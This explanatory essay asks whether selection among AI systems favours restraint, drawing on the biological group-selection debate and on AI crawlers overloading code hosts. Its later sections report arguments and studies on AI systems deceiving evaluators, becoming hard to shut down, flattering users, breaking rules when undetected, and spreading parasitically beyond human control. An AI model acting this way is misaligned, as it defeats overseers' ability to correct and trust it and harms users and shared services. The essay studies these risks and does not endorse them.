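# Does selection among competing AI systems favour restraint or runaway exploitation?

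## What selection among AI systems means, and what restraint would be

Selection among AI systems is the process by which some models and agents become more common than others because people, or other programs, copy them more and discard them less. Most of these agents are language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools that let them search, write code or call other services for a user. They share resources such as websites, software services and computing power with everybody else. An agent that takes more of a shared resource may do its job better and win more users, but if enough agents like it spread, the resource gets worse for all of them. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about the same problem in animals, namely whether evolution can produce creatures that eat or breed less than they could and so spare their food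 supply. Much of the vocabulary for AI comes from that argument.

### Lewontin's conditions, applied to software

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the usual test for whether a population evolves by selection in *The Units of Selection*. It has three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objected that the last condition is too strict, because only the trait that affects fitness needs to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height has by then stopped affecting how many offspring individuals have.

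Selection does not require genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as Mendelian inheritance. Selection can also happen without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster. AI systems could therefore be under selection long before they run short of anything. Restraint becomes an issue only when a resource is limited.

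Godfrey-Smith would accept that AI systems can undergo selection even though engineers design most variants on purpose and people do most of the choosing. Selection can work on variation that somebody has steered, though it then explains less of the result, and he sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to a world where many developers build many systems with different features, and competition determines which features become common. That is a fair start, but it leaves open which of at least four candidates counts as the individual under selection.

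| Level | What varies | What carries over | Copying and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The memory and files that one agent has built up | The saved state | Someone duplicates the agent or shuts it down |
| Configuration | The model, its system prompt (standing instructions) and its tools | The setup, reused with or without changes | Users adopt the setup or drop it |
| Model lineage | The model's internal values, its training data and methods | Whatever a new version takes from an older one | A developer builds a successor or retires the line |
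| Company | Products, policies, habits of engineering | Staff, code and practices, including those that rivals imitate | Investors and imitators multiply the approach, or the firm shrinks |

The case for selection is weakest for running instances. A thousand instances of one configuration start out identical, so shutting down half of them doesn't change the mix. For selection to occur, instances would have to become different, for example by accumulating notes, and someone would then have to copy the successful ones along with their notes. Removal alone is a borderline case even in biology. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies faster and nobody reproduces, and is inclined to call that only a part of selection. Whether removal alone counts rarely matters for configurations, since a user who drops one usually takes up another. Configurations are also the easiest to change,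 because anyone can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

Selection at one level can work against selection at another. In Lewontin's example, mutant particles crowd out normal ones inside the cells of the mould *Aspergillus*, but a mould that carries only mutant particles dies. Similarly, an AI agent could win users by flooding a website with requests, but get its whole company banned as a result. SourceHut (2025), a small service that hosts programmers' code, blocked several cloud providers in March 2025, including Google's and Microsoft's, because so much bot traffic came from their networks. Well-behaved programs on those networks also lost access unless their owners wrote in to ask for an exception.

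### Common pools, public goods and three ways things can go

A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw on, and whatever one takes is gone for the others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that call the same service, which has a cap on requests. The assistants do not know one another and cannot negotiate. Each can call aggressively or hold back, and if too many call aggressively, the service slows down for everyone.

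A public good is a benefit that some give up resources to produce and that others can enjoy without contributing. Suppose an agent spends its user's money on repairing a fault in a piece of free software and publishes the repair. Every other agent can then use the repair without leaving less for the rest. The temptation is to contribute nothing, whereas with a common pool it is to take too much.

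Willis and colleagues model both as repeated games. In the public goods game, each player starts a round with one unit. Contributed units double, and all players share the result equally. When four players all contribute, each ends the round with 2 units. If one keeps its unit, it ends with 2.5 and the others with 1.5. A player in this group gets back only half of the unit it contributes, and in a group of 64 it would get back only a thirty-second. Each round starts afresh, whatever happened in the one before.

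In the common-pool game, damage to the stock carries over from one round to the next. With *n* players and a stock *S*, a restrained player takes *S*/2*n* and an intensive one takes twice that. The remaining stock, *S′*, then grows to *S′* + 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*k*), where *k* is the most that the resource can hold. With four players and a full stock of 16, each player takes 2 if all hold back, and the remaining 8 units grow back to 16. If one player takes 4 instead, only 6 units remain, and the stock recovers to 13.5. If nobody changes strategy over the game's twenty rounds, the heavy user collects about 46 units and each of the others about 23. Had all four held back, each would have collected 40.

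The heavy user does better than its neighbours, and better than it would if everyone held back, but the group does worse. Biologists would call it a cheater because it benefits from what others leave unused while leaving less itself. With one heavy user in four, the resource survives, and the stock falls towards 7 units and stays there. With two, the stock shrinks by at least a quarter every round, towards nothing. If all four are heavy users, it is gone after the first round and cannot grow back. Under these equations, a fixed mixture of users can sustain the resource only if more than two thirds of them hold back.

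Restraint, cheating and collapse are therefore separate outcomes, and a claim that "selection favours the selfish" may mean either of the last two. Cheaters can live for a long time on a resource that others maintain. If everybody takes double, everybody is exploiting the resource and there is no one left to cheat. Collapse means that the resource, or the population living on it, falls too low to recover, so a service that slows down on Friday and is fine by Monday has not collapsed.

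### Two code hosts and their crawlers

Actual cases often mix the two kinds of resource. The site kernel.org holds the source code of the Linux operating system, with its full history. That history is close to a public good, since copying it leaves as much for the next person. The machines that serve it are a common pool. In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) describes how crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, now burden those machines to collect text for training language models. The site gets about 6 million requests a day for individual changes to the code. He estimates, on what he says are generous assumptions, that about 2 percent of the traffic is legitimate. Of the 90 processor cores that serve the site, 14 to 16 do nothing but prepare pages for crawlers.

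SourceHut has far less capacity to spare. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, DeVault (2025), reported dozens of brief outages a week and said that in some weeks the crawlers took up anywhere from a fifth to all of his working time. The incident notice of March 2025 stayed open for a week, until SourceHut began requiring visitors' browsers to solve a computational puzzle before they could load its web pages. In June 2026 SourceHut (2026) announced that crawlers had got past its defences again, and it switched off many of its web pages for everyone to keep the load manageable.

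Neither site has collapsed. Ryabitsev writes that kernel.org usually responds quickly, and that when it goes down, the cause is usually badly designed automated testing rather than crawlers. But he too is turning off features, mainly for visitors who do not log in. Unlike a fish stock, computing capacity recovers as soon as the load drops. Open access might not return, though, if enough operators decide that they can no longer sustain it.

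The owner of a large shared service can delay overload for a time by buying more capacity. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026), which runs the best-known code-hosting service, names the growth of software development by AI agents as the main driver of its load. The company began a tenfold expansion in October 2025 and by February was planning for a thirtyfold one, but its services still reached their limits. In its report on August, GitHub (2026) described a traffic peak that overloaded one data centre, and client programs that made the problem worse by repeatedly retrying failed requests. GitHub did not blame AI agents for that incident, but retrying shows the dilemma of a shared service on a small scale, because a program that retries at once may be served sooner but adds load when the service is already overloaded.

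It is harder to say how much of the crawlers' behaviour is due to selection. According to Ryabitsev, the early bots identified themselves, and administrators blocked them. Later bots posed as ordinary browsers, and administrators blocked their addresses. Now the requests come from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which makes four or five requests and disappears. Blocking removed the crawlers that identified themselves first, which created selective pressure towards disguise. But a server log cannot show whether disguised crawlers displaced the others or the same operators rewrote their software, and only displacement would be selection in Lewontin's sense.

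### Restraint is not thrift

Restraint means giving up some immediate benefit by using less of a shared resource than one could, so that the resource lasts. For example, *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) proposes a rule for SourceHut's terms of service that automated tools should request data no faster than the service can handle without getting worse for other users. A crawler that follows this rule collects less data in a day than one that ignores it.

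Thrift also lowers the load, but it pays for itself. An agent that makes fewer calls because its user pays for each one is thrifty, and there is no mystery about why such agents would spread. To tell the two apart, hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and ask whether the system that cut back is now better or worse off. Only if it is worse off does its survival need a special explanation. (An agent that uses little because the service has throttled it shows neither quality.)

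Restraint can be hard to distinguish from thrift, as the crawlers show. Anyone can download the entire Linux history with a single command. The crawlers instead request its 1.48 million changes one web page at a time, then do the same for the 922 near-identical copies of the project on the same site. Ryabitsev calls this the stupidest possible way of doing it. If he is right, using the efficient method is thrift, and competition should eliminate the wasteful crawlers. But according to DeVault, building a proper connection to every site would cost the AI companies money, while indiscriminate scraping leaves the hosts to pay for the waste. If so, wasteful crawling is cheaper for the companies, and switching to the efficient method would be restraint.

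The evidence slightly favours DeVault's view. About a third of the requests to kernel.org now come with a solved puzzle, so the scrapers' operators are spending computation to keep scraping, and they still have not switched. The reason may be that nobody there has checked what the computation costs.

### Selection, training and an agent's own reasoning

A system may also hold back, or fail to, for reasons other than selection, such as training. A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numerical values in response to scores on its output, which requires no rival models. A model that earned its scores by finishing tasks fast, however much it harmed shared services, would be exploitative before any user compared it with another. Selection begins when users or developers choose among trained models. A developer combines training and selection when it trains several candidates and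 releases the best, and a successor can inherit what its predecessor learned. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN, in a press release on AI that evolves, lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the differences from living organisms.

Reasoning can also change how an agent behaves. An agent may slow down when it notices that a service is near its limit, then not bother the next day under different instructions, without any change in which agents make up the population. Willis and colleagues separate reasoning from selection by design. Each model writes its strategy once, in words and then as program code, under instructions to be either collective or selfish. The code can react to a shrinking stock within a game, but it does not change from one game to the next. Simulated users then look at how their peers have fared and copy the model and attitude of the more successful. If restrained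 play becomes rarer over the generations, the cause is copying, apart from a little random variation, because the agents cannot revise their strategies. Outside the laboratory, the two cannot be separated so cleanly. An agent may show restraint in using a website because of its training, its instructions or its own judgement, so its restraint alone is not evidence that selection rewards such behaviour.

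Views differ on whether selection favours restraint. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that exploitation wins, because competition spreads whatever gains most for itself. Another view is that restraint can win where systems are divided into separate groups and the more productive groups spread. The four restrained players above take 160 units in total, compared with about 115 for a group with one heavy user. A third view is that the outcome depends on who controls copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore distinguish two kinds of scenario in *Evolvable AI* (2026): "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success simply means spreading.

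## The dispute over animal restraint: Wynne-Edwards and Williams

Biologists had a similar disagreement about animals in the 1960s. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), Vero Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, argued that many animals keep their numbers low enough to spare their food supply. He thought they did this because groups with the habit outlast groups without it. George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, attacked the idea in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Most biologists sided with Williams, although part of the case against Wynne-Edwards rested on a model with one very harsh assumption.

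### Wynne-Edwards's case

Wynne-Edwards wanted to explain why most animal populations stay fairly constant. In *Population Control in Animals*, a 1964 Scientific American article for general readers, he argued that animals' social behaviour limits reproduction before they overexploit their food. In his account, animals compete for "conventional prizes", such as a territory or a high rank, as substitutes for food, and the losers do not breed. If they fought over the food itself, they would eat too much of it and leave less for later years. Because the number of territories is limited, the number of breeding animals stops rising while there is still food to spare.

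The limit has to change with the food supply, so the animals need some way to tell how crowded they are. Wynne-Edwards thought many social displays served this purpose, and he called them epideictic displays. When birds flock at dusk or sing together at dawn, each can gauge how many others there are, and in a crowded year fewer go on to breed. Biologists have not yet shown conclusively that any display works this way.

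Wynne-Edwards's main example in later years was the red grouse, a game bird of the Scottish moors. Egerton's *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55* describes a decline in its numbers that began around 1880 and led to an official inquiry. Male grouse compete for territories, and the outcome determines how many pairs breed. The losers become outcasts, and many of them die. He thought the outcasts give up and die instead of continuing to eat, which would be an extreme form of restraint because it leaves the food to the territory owners and their descendants.

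Wynne-Edwards did not think that selection between individuals or between species could produce such behaviour. Histories of Ecology's *Wynne-Edwards regarded groups as a third level of selection* (2011) quotes him as saying that neither "would be at all effective". He therefore added a level in between, the local group. Many animals return to breed near where they were born, so a local population can hold the same ground for a very long time. In a passage reprinted in Histories of Ecology's *What did Wynne-Edwards (1962) actually propose?* (2011), he called survival "the supreme prize in evolution". In his account, populations that are better adapted socially outlive their neighbours and eventually colonise the ground that less successful groups have vacated.

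The sociologist Alexander Carr-Saunders had made a similar argument about humans in 1922, as the economist Bergstrom (2002) notes in *Evolution of Social Behavior*. Carr-Saunders claimed that early societies used abortion, infanticide and long periods of abstinence to keep their populations near the size that gave each person the most food. He thought that people maximising their own offspring would not do this, and that only selection between groups could explain it.

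Wynne-Edwards knew that the interests of a group and its members could conflict. He wrote that social life could "override the advantage of the individual members" for the sake of the group's survival, but he had no account of how. Suppose that one grouse ignores the contest, breeds anyway and passes on the habit. Its young eat the food that the others have spared, and the next generation contains more birds like it. Pointing out that some groups die out and others spread isn't enough, as John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler observed in 1988. Those differences between groups must also be strong enough, and closely enough tied to how the members behave, to outweigh selection within each group.

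### Lack's principle: fewer eggs, more young

The ornithologist David Lack had already proposed a rival explanation of small families in 1954. In his account, natural selection adjusts the number of eggs in a clutch to the largest number of young that the parents can, on average, feed. A bird that lays more eggs than this ends up with fewer surviving young, because it divides the same food among too many chicks. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

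| Eggs laid | Share surviving in an ordinary year | Fledglings | Share surviving in a crowded year | Fledglings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 2.7 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 85% | 3.4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 76% | 3.8 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 35% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 40% | 2.8 | 20% | 1.4 |

In an ordinary year, a bird raises the most young from a clutch of five eggs. A bird that could lay seven but stops at five raises 3.8 young instead of 2.8. It gives up nothing by stopping, so it is thrifty, in the sense used earlier for crawlers, rather than restrained.

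True restraint would mean stopping at four. Suppose 99 birds in a hundred do this and the other one lays five. If daughters lay as many eggs as their mothers and the two types are otherwise identical, the five-egg type grows about 12 percent faster per generation and makes up half the population after a little over forty generations. The extra chicks may eventually leave less food for everybody, but the restrained birds' share of the population still shrinks as long as the shortage affects both types equally.

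Wynne-Edwards had collected many cases in which animals breed less when their population is dense, and he took them as evidence of regulation for the common good. But in the crowded year in the table, food is short and the best clutch falls from five to four, so a bird that lays four is doing the best it can for itself. The population ends up with fewer young, as Wynne-Edwards would predict, without any bird making a sacrifice.

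Even a clutch below Lack's number would not prove Wynne-Edwards right. Williams pointed out in 1966 that the strain of raising young can reduce parents' chance of surviving to breed again. Suppose a bird that lays five eggs a year has a 50 percent chance of surviving to the next season, while one that lays four has a 60 percent chance. The first will breed for two seasons on average and the second for two and a half. At the ordinary-year rates, the first raises 7.6 young over its life and the second 8.5. So an observer who sees a bird raising fewer young than it could this year can't tell from that alone whether it will raise fewer over its life.

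### Williams on benefits and adaptations

Williams's book argued more generally that a trait may benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. He called adaptation an "onerous concept" that biologists should use only where they have to. In his example, fast deer escape from predators more often, so selection produces fast deer and therefore a fast herd. The herd may well survive longer because of its speed, but that speed results from selection on individual deer, not on herds. Williams reserved the term biotic adaptation for features that had evolved because they helped a group, and he doubted that there were many.

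The same caution applies to crawlers: their restraint would help to keep websites open, but that is no evidence that selection favours it.

Williams also argued that biologists should prefer an individual-level explanation to a group-level one when both fit the facts. He then went through Wynne-Edwards's evidence looking for individual advantages, several of which Bergstrom summarises. For example, an animal may defend a larger territory than it needs in a normal year because it will need the extra space in a bad one. Williams also listed behaviour that makes sense for the individual but is hard to explain as a service to the group.

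His other main argument was that individuals are born and die much faster than groups form or disappear. In the example above, birds that lay five eggs need about forty generations to become the majority. Selection between groups could stop them only if the groups they had taken over failed, and restrained groups settled the empty ground, before the habit spread everywhere. The biologist Jerry Coyne used the same argument decades later in *My review of E. O. Wilson's The Social Conquest of Earth* (2014), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He added that even if group selection had once established restraint, selection within each group would start to undo it.

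The preference for simpler explanations tells a biologist what to assume when evidence is lacking, but it is not itself evidence. Histories of Ecology's *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) goes further and calls Williams's chapter on the subject a piece of advocacy that relies partly on just-so stories. That seems too harsh, because Williams only had to show that the same observations had another possible explanation, and a plausible story is enough for that. The argument about speed is stronger than the one about simplicity, but group selection might keep up with individual selection if groups lasted only a few generations or if cheaters gained very little.

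Research on grouse shows how easily the two sides could argue about different questions. When researchers implanted testosterone in territorial males, the birds became more aggressive, some males lost their territories, and the number of breeding birds in the area fell sharply. Matthiopoulos and colleagues (2005), in *Socially Induced Red Grouse Population Cycles Need Abrupt Transitions between Tolerance and Aggression*, take this as clear evidence that territorial behaviour can limit a grouse population. Wynne-Edwards was right about that, but an aggressive male that drives others off the moor is hardly showing restraint, and the experiment did not test whether the behaviour evolved for the good of the group.

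It also does not settle how much of the rise and fall in grouse numbers comes from behaviour. *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse* (Mougeot and colleagues, 2014) reviews decades of work that weighs behaviour against climate, food and parasites. In *Territory economics and population stability*, von Schantz (1991) remarks that ecologists kept the idea of social regulation long after they had dropped Wynne-Edwards's explanation for it. He re-examined the idea purely in terms of individual advantage and was sceptical of one version, in which animals defend more than they need to survive and breed, because the effort would be wasted.

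### Maynard Smith's haystacks

Williams had argued mostly in words. The British biologist John Maynard Smith had already tried to work out the conditions group selection would need to succeed. He listed three in a 1964 letter to *Nature* replying to Wynne-Edwards. Groups must stay apart for a time, because restrained animals lose out in mixed groups. One animal or very few must found each group, since otherwise no group would consist of restrained animals alone. A greedy group that runs out of food must not be able to move straight on to its neighbours' supply.

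He then imagined a species of mouse that meets all three conditions and lives only in haystacks. As the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes the cycle in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8*, a single fertilised female settles each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole meadow and settle a new set of haystacks.

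Some mice are timid and others aggressive. A haystack with only timid mice produces more young by the end of the season. But if a haystack contains both types, the aggressive mice replace the timid ones completely before any mice leave.

In Bergstrom's restatement of the model, two mice found each haystack and reproduce without mating, which leaves the mathematics the same. Two aggressive founders produce *r* descendants, and two timid founders produce *r*(1 + *K*), where *K* measures how much the group gains from restraint. A mixed pair also produces *r* descendants, all of them aggressive. If a share *x* of founders is timid, a timid founder leaves *xr*(1 + *K*)/2 descendants on average, and an aggressive founder leaves *xr* + (1 − *x*)*r*/2. The timid type therefore becomes more common only if *xK* is greater than 1.

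When *K* is less than 1, a timid haystack produces less than twice as many mice as an aggressive one, and aggressive mice always take over. When *K* is greater than 1, the result depends on the initial share of timid mice. For example, if timid haystacks produce three times as many mice, *K* is 2, and timid mice take over if they make up more than half the founders but disappear if they make up less.

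Under these assumptions, restraint could persist in a population that already had it, but it is very hard to see how it could have become common in the first place. If only one founder in a hundred is timid, a timid founder will almost always share its haystack with an aggressive mouse and leave no descendants. For the timid type to spread from there, a haystack of timid mice would have to produce more than 101 times as many mice as a haystack of aggressive ones.

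### The assumption that made restraint look hopeless

Most of this difficulty comes from the assumption that timid mice vanish from every mixed haystack. Wilson complains in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* that this makes them as disadvantaged within groups as possible. Selection within a group usually takes time, and if the mice leave before it has finished, some timid ones will be among them.

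The table below gives the number of descendants per founder when an aggressive haystack produces 100 mice and a timid one 300. The third column follows Maynard Smith. The fourth is based on the assumption that a mixed haystack produces 200 mice, halfway between the other two, and that 60 of them are still timid when they leave. Those two figures are again only illustrative.

| Founder | Its companion | If aggressive mice take over completely | If replacement is gradual |
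|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | Timid | 150 | 150 |
| Aggressive | Timid | 100 | 140 |
| Timid | Aggressive | 0 | 60 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 50 | 50 |

In the fourth column, a timid founder leaves more descendants than an aggressive one whichever companion it has, 150 against 140 with a timid companion and 60 against 50 with an aggressive one. Timid mice now spread even when they start out rare. Their share still drops from a half to 30 percent in every mixed haystack, but their presence raises the haystack's total number of descendants enough to make up for it.

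A small change reverses this. If only 40 of the 200 mice in a mixed haystack are timid at the end, an aggressive founder does better than a timid one whether its companion is timid (160 against 150) or aggressive (50 against 40), and restraint dies out. Relaxing the assumption therefore does not prove Wynne-Edwards right, because the outcome then depends on how fast cheaters spread and how much the group gains from restraint, both of which can be measured.

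Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that many biologists had come to judge group selection by Maynard Smith's model, even though a single cheater was enough to ruin a group in that model. Restraint could then survive only if groups with cheaters died out as fast as new cheaters appeared. Histories of Ecology defends Maynard Smith against the charge of bias, on the grounds that he chose isolated groups and very few founders because he thought these would help group selection. Both have a point, since the model forms groups in a way that favours restraint but makes restraint as hard as possible to maintain within them.

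Pollock also objected that Wynne-Edwards had never claimed that animals live in sealed groups. Wynne-Edwards had written about populations spread continuously over the land, whose members tend to stay near their birthplace. Maynard Smith would reply that the theory needs sealed groups even if Wynne-Edwards never claimed they exist. Researchers have since tested this with models of predators and prey spread over a landscape.

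In 1976, Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel generalised the haystack model to groups of any size, in which cooperators give up some of their own reproduction to help everybody in the group reproduce. Bergstrom reports that they found that if groups break up quickly, cooperation spreads only when a cooperator's own share of the benefit exceeds what it gives up, in which case it needs no group selection. If groups stay together long enough, a population of cooperators can resist cheaters even when a cooperator's share is smaller than what it gives up. A cheater that helps to found a group of cooperators does well at first, but its descendants eventually take over and the group's growth slows. By the time the group breaks up, the cheater has fewer descendants than it would have had as a cooperator. However, a population of cheaters is equally stable, so the problem of how cooperation gets started remains.

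Both versions of the model start from founders that have come together at random. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, identify two ways for costly helping to survive. Either groups must stay isolated for several generations, or helpers must end up with other helpers more often than they would by chance. Helping can survive in their simulations even though mutation prevents any group from staying free of cheaters for long. Cooper and Wallace therefore show that a group doesn't have to consist wholly of altruists, whereas Maynard Smith still wrote in 1993 that the problem was to explain how one could come to do so.

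If groups form at random and last for only one round, selection cannot favour restraint. The restrained and selfish types face the same mix of companions, and the selfish type does better with each of them, so it must also do better on average.

### Concession, reassertion and what remained

In 1978 Wynne-Edwards wrote that he accepted the consensus among theoretical biologists that no credible model would let slow group selection overtake the faster spread of selfish genes. Richard Dawkins quotes the passage in his notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Wynne-Edwards did not keep to this concession about theory.

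In 1986, at the age of 80, Wynne-Edwards published *Evolution Through Group Selection*. In her review, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard (1986) quotes his admission that in 1962 he had been "unable to suggest" how cooperators could match the fitness of freeloaders, and that most evolutionists had rejected his theory for this reason. He still insisted that adaptations for the common good could evolve only through selection between groups, and he now thought this could happen because cooperators leave their descendants a productive food supply as well as their genes. By his own account, a theoretical paper Wilson published in 1975 was enough to get him started on the book.

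Wynne-Edwards again used the outcast grouse as his main example, but West-Eberhard argued that kin selection explained them more simply than the models he preferred. William Hamilton had shown in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to them, multiplied by the chance that they share the gene, is greater than the cost to the helper. Maynard Smith named this process kin selection. Grouse tend to breed near where they hatched, so the food that outcasts leave uneaten probably goes to their relatives. West-Eberhard found it incredible that Wynne-Edwards never mentioned the similarity. He also didn't cite Williams's 1966 book.

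She offered another way to reconcile the two sides. Territories might first evolve because they help their owners, and then happen to protect the population from extinction. This benefit to the group might help the behaviour persist, even though it was not why the behaviour arose. She also thought the 1962 book would have counted as a brilliant achievement if Wynne-Edwards had built it on individual selection, because most of the patterns he described did not depend on his explanation.

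By then the dispute was about how strong group selection was, rather than whether it could happen at all. West-Eberhard quotes Maynard Smith's 1976 verdict: "The argument is quantitative, not qualitative." Williams had won on the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that a population holds back for the good of the group has to show that selection between groups is strong enough to produce that restraint, and cannot infer this from the benefit to the group. Wilson accepts this too, and names the principle after Williams in ProSocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*. He writes that groups can evolve into units that work for a common end only if selection between them is strong enough to counteract the disruptive selection within them.

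Biologists still dispute how often that happens in nature. Wilson thinks the principle applies to human societies as much as to other species. Coyne sees no evidence that group selection has ever mattered in evolution.

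## The view that competition will select AI systems for exploitation

Williams taught biologists not to assume that restraint will evolve just because it benefits the group. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that competition between companies and between armies will spread selfish AI systems. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect a similar outcome wherever AI systems can copy themselves without human control. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which small computer programs evolved to exploit one another.

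### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. The full argument has five premises.

1. AI systems differ, and new ones resemble old ones because developers copy, modify and imitate what already exists.
2. Companies and armies adopt the systems that help them beat their rivals, so some variants spread faster than others.
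3. This competition will outweigh the intentions of careful designers, since developers who give up performance for safety lose ground to those who do not.
4. A system that promotes its own spread at the expense of others has an advantage over one that does not.
5. The mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with humans.

If all five hold, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* says that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect, while Hendrycks's lecture slides on the paper state more firmly that advanced AIs "will be selfish".

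He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them is selfish in this sense, although it overuses no shared resource. Selfishness is therefore broader than exploitation.

Hendrycks's best argument that selfish systems have an advantage is that they have more options. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would benefit it. It may rarely do so, but when it does, it does better than the first.

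The same reasoning applies to crawlers. Suppose one crawler always stays within a website's request limit, and another does so only where the site would otherwise block it. The two behave identically on sites that enforce their limits, but the second collects more from sites that don't. It does worse only if it misjudges the risk and gets blocked. A more capable crawler would make that mistake less often, so the advantage of loose constraints should grow as AI improves.

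Some selfish traits would spread even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off is a nuisance. After a few rounds of cost-cutting, the entangled one is more likely to still be running. Similarly, users who cannot check AIs' work will keep the one that seems most useful, even if another is more useful.

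*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this last problem in AIs that design their own successors. Each AI has a level of real capability and a strategy for deceiving its evaluators. These vary independently, and an AI's fitness is the sum of their contributions. Evolution then optimises both, even though deception does not improve the AI's work. The model assumes that deception increases fitness, so it cannot show how often this is true. It does suggest that judging AIs by objective criteria instead of human impressions would partly solve the problem. AIs would then gain nothing by fooling people, though they might still find ways to score well without doing what the criteria were meant to measure.

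*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some experimental support for this view. Its language-model agents adapted their strategies through repeated competition and, without guidance, drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. But the agents were revising their own behaviour, so the drift may be due more to learning than to selection among agents.

Hendrycks also thinks that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better, but its decisions are much harder to explain. Developers accepted less transparency to get better performance. This is good evidence that competition can remove a trait people value, but weak evidence that it favours selfishness, because AlphaZero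 gains only at the expense of its opponent in a game.

Selection for exploitation is more worrying because AI systems could evolve much faster than animals. In the earlier example, the birds that laid five eggs needed decades to make up half the population. If users copied and modified an agent's configuration every week, a variant with the same advantage would reach that share in less than a year. Hendrycks expects that AIs may eventually go through several generations in minutes.

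### Why kinship, reciprocity and groups might not protect humans

Animals cooperate, sometimes at great cost to themselves, so Hendrycks has to explain why the same mechanisms would not lead AI systems to treat humans well. He goes through the main ones in turn.

Kin selection works only between individuals that share genes. AIs and humans share none, so kin selection would not favour AIs helping humans, however great the benefit. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. If kin selection shaped AI systems, it would lead them to favour other AIs.

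Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because a raven can do little in return. Hendrycks thinks that AIs might have reason to cooperate with humans while the two are about equally capable, but that this reason would fade as the AIs pulled ahead. A good reputation among humans would lose its value in the same way.

For group selection to favour cooperation with humans, groups of humans and AIs would have to outcompete groups of AIs alone, which they could do only if the humans contributed something. Even when group selection produces cooperation, it does so within groups. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous to members of their own troop and vicious to those of other troops.

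Hendrycks doesn't expect intelligence to solve the problem either. Understanding morality would be enough to make highly intelligent AIs safe only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. He considers each of these possible but not certain. He puts more hope in well-designed incentives, safeguards inside the AI that work like a conscience, and institutions that restrain the selfish.

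This argument is fairly persuasive about relations between AIs and humans, but much less so about resources that AIs share with one another, because Hendrycks allows that kinship and reciprocity could make AIs cooperate among themselves. Suppose a thousand copies of one configuration are almost the only users of an online service. If copies of a variant that called the service less often used it together, their restraint would mostly benefit one another, and it could spread by kin selection. People who use the same service might also benefit, or the copies might leave them nothing. The argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about whom AIs will cooperate with, and it does not settle whether they will use up what they share.

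### Breeders, ecosystems and the loss of control

Müller and colleagues write about what they call evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They think this may soon describe the AI market, though they do not claim that it already does. In their account, the danger depends on who decides what gets copied.

In a breeder scenario, people select which AI systems to keep and build on. A developer might write a hundred versions of a system prompt, test them all on the same tasks, keep the best five and produce new versions from those. A version that passes the tests by cheating can spread for a while, but the developer can change the tests once someone notices.

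In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves or spread without anyone's permission, and a variant becomes common simply because it is copied more. It could achieve this by being useful, but using another system's work, taking its computing time or tricking people into running more copies would work just as well, and nobody can change the selection criteria. Müller and colleagues therefore expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation to appear reliably, even among very simple systems.

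On this view, evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

Many real cases would fall between the two scenarios. The paper, as quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points to models that anyone can download and modify. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that keep people engaged, and criminals may favour those that are good at attacking computers. Later selection can therefore undo the first round. Boudry, a philosopher, replies that people still do the choosing in all these cases. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the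 scenarios useful but object that it lacks the measurable thresholds a regulator needs to tell when to step in.

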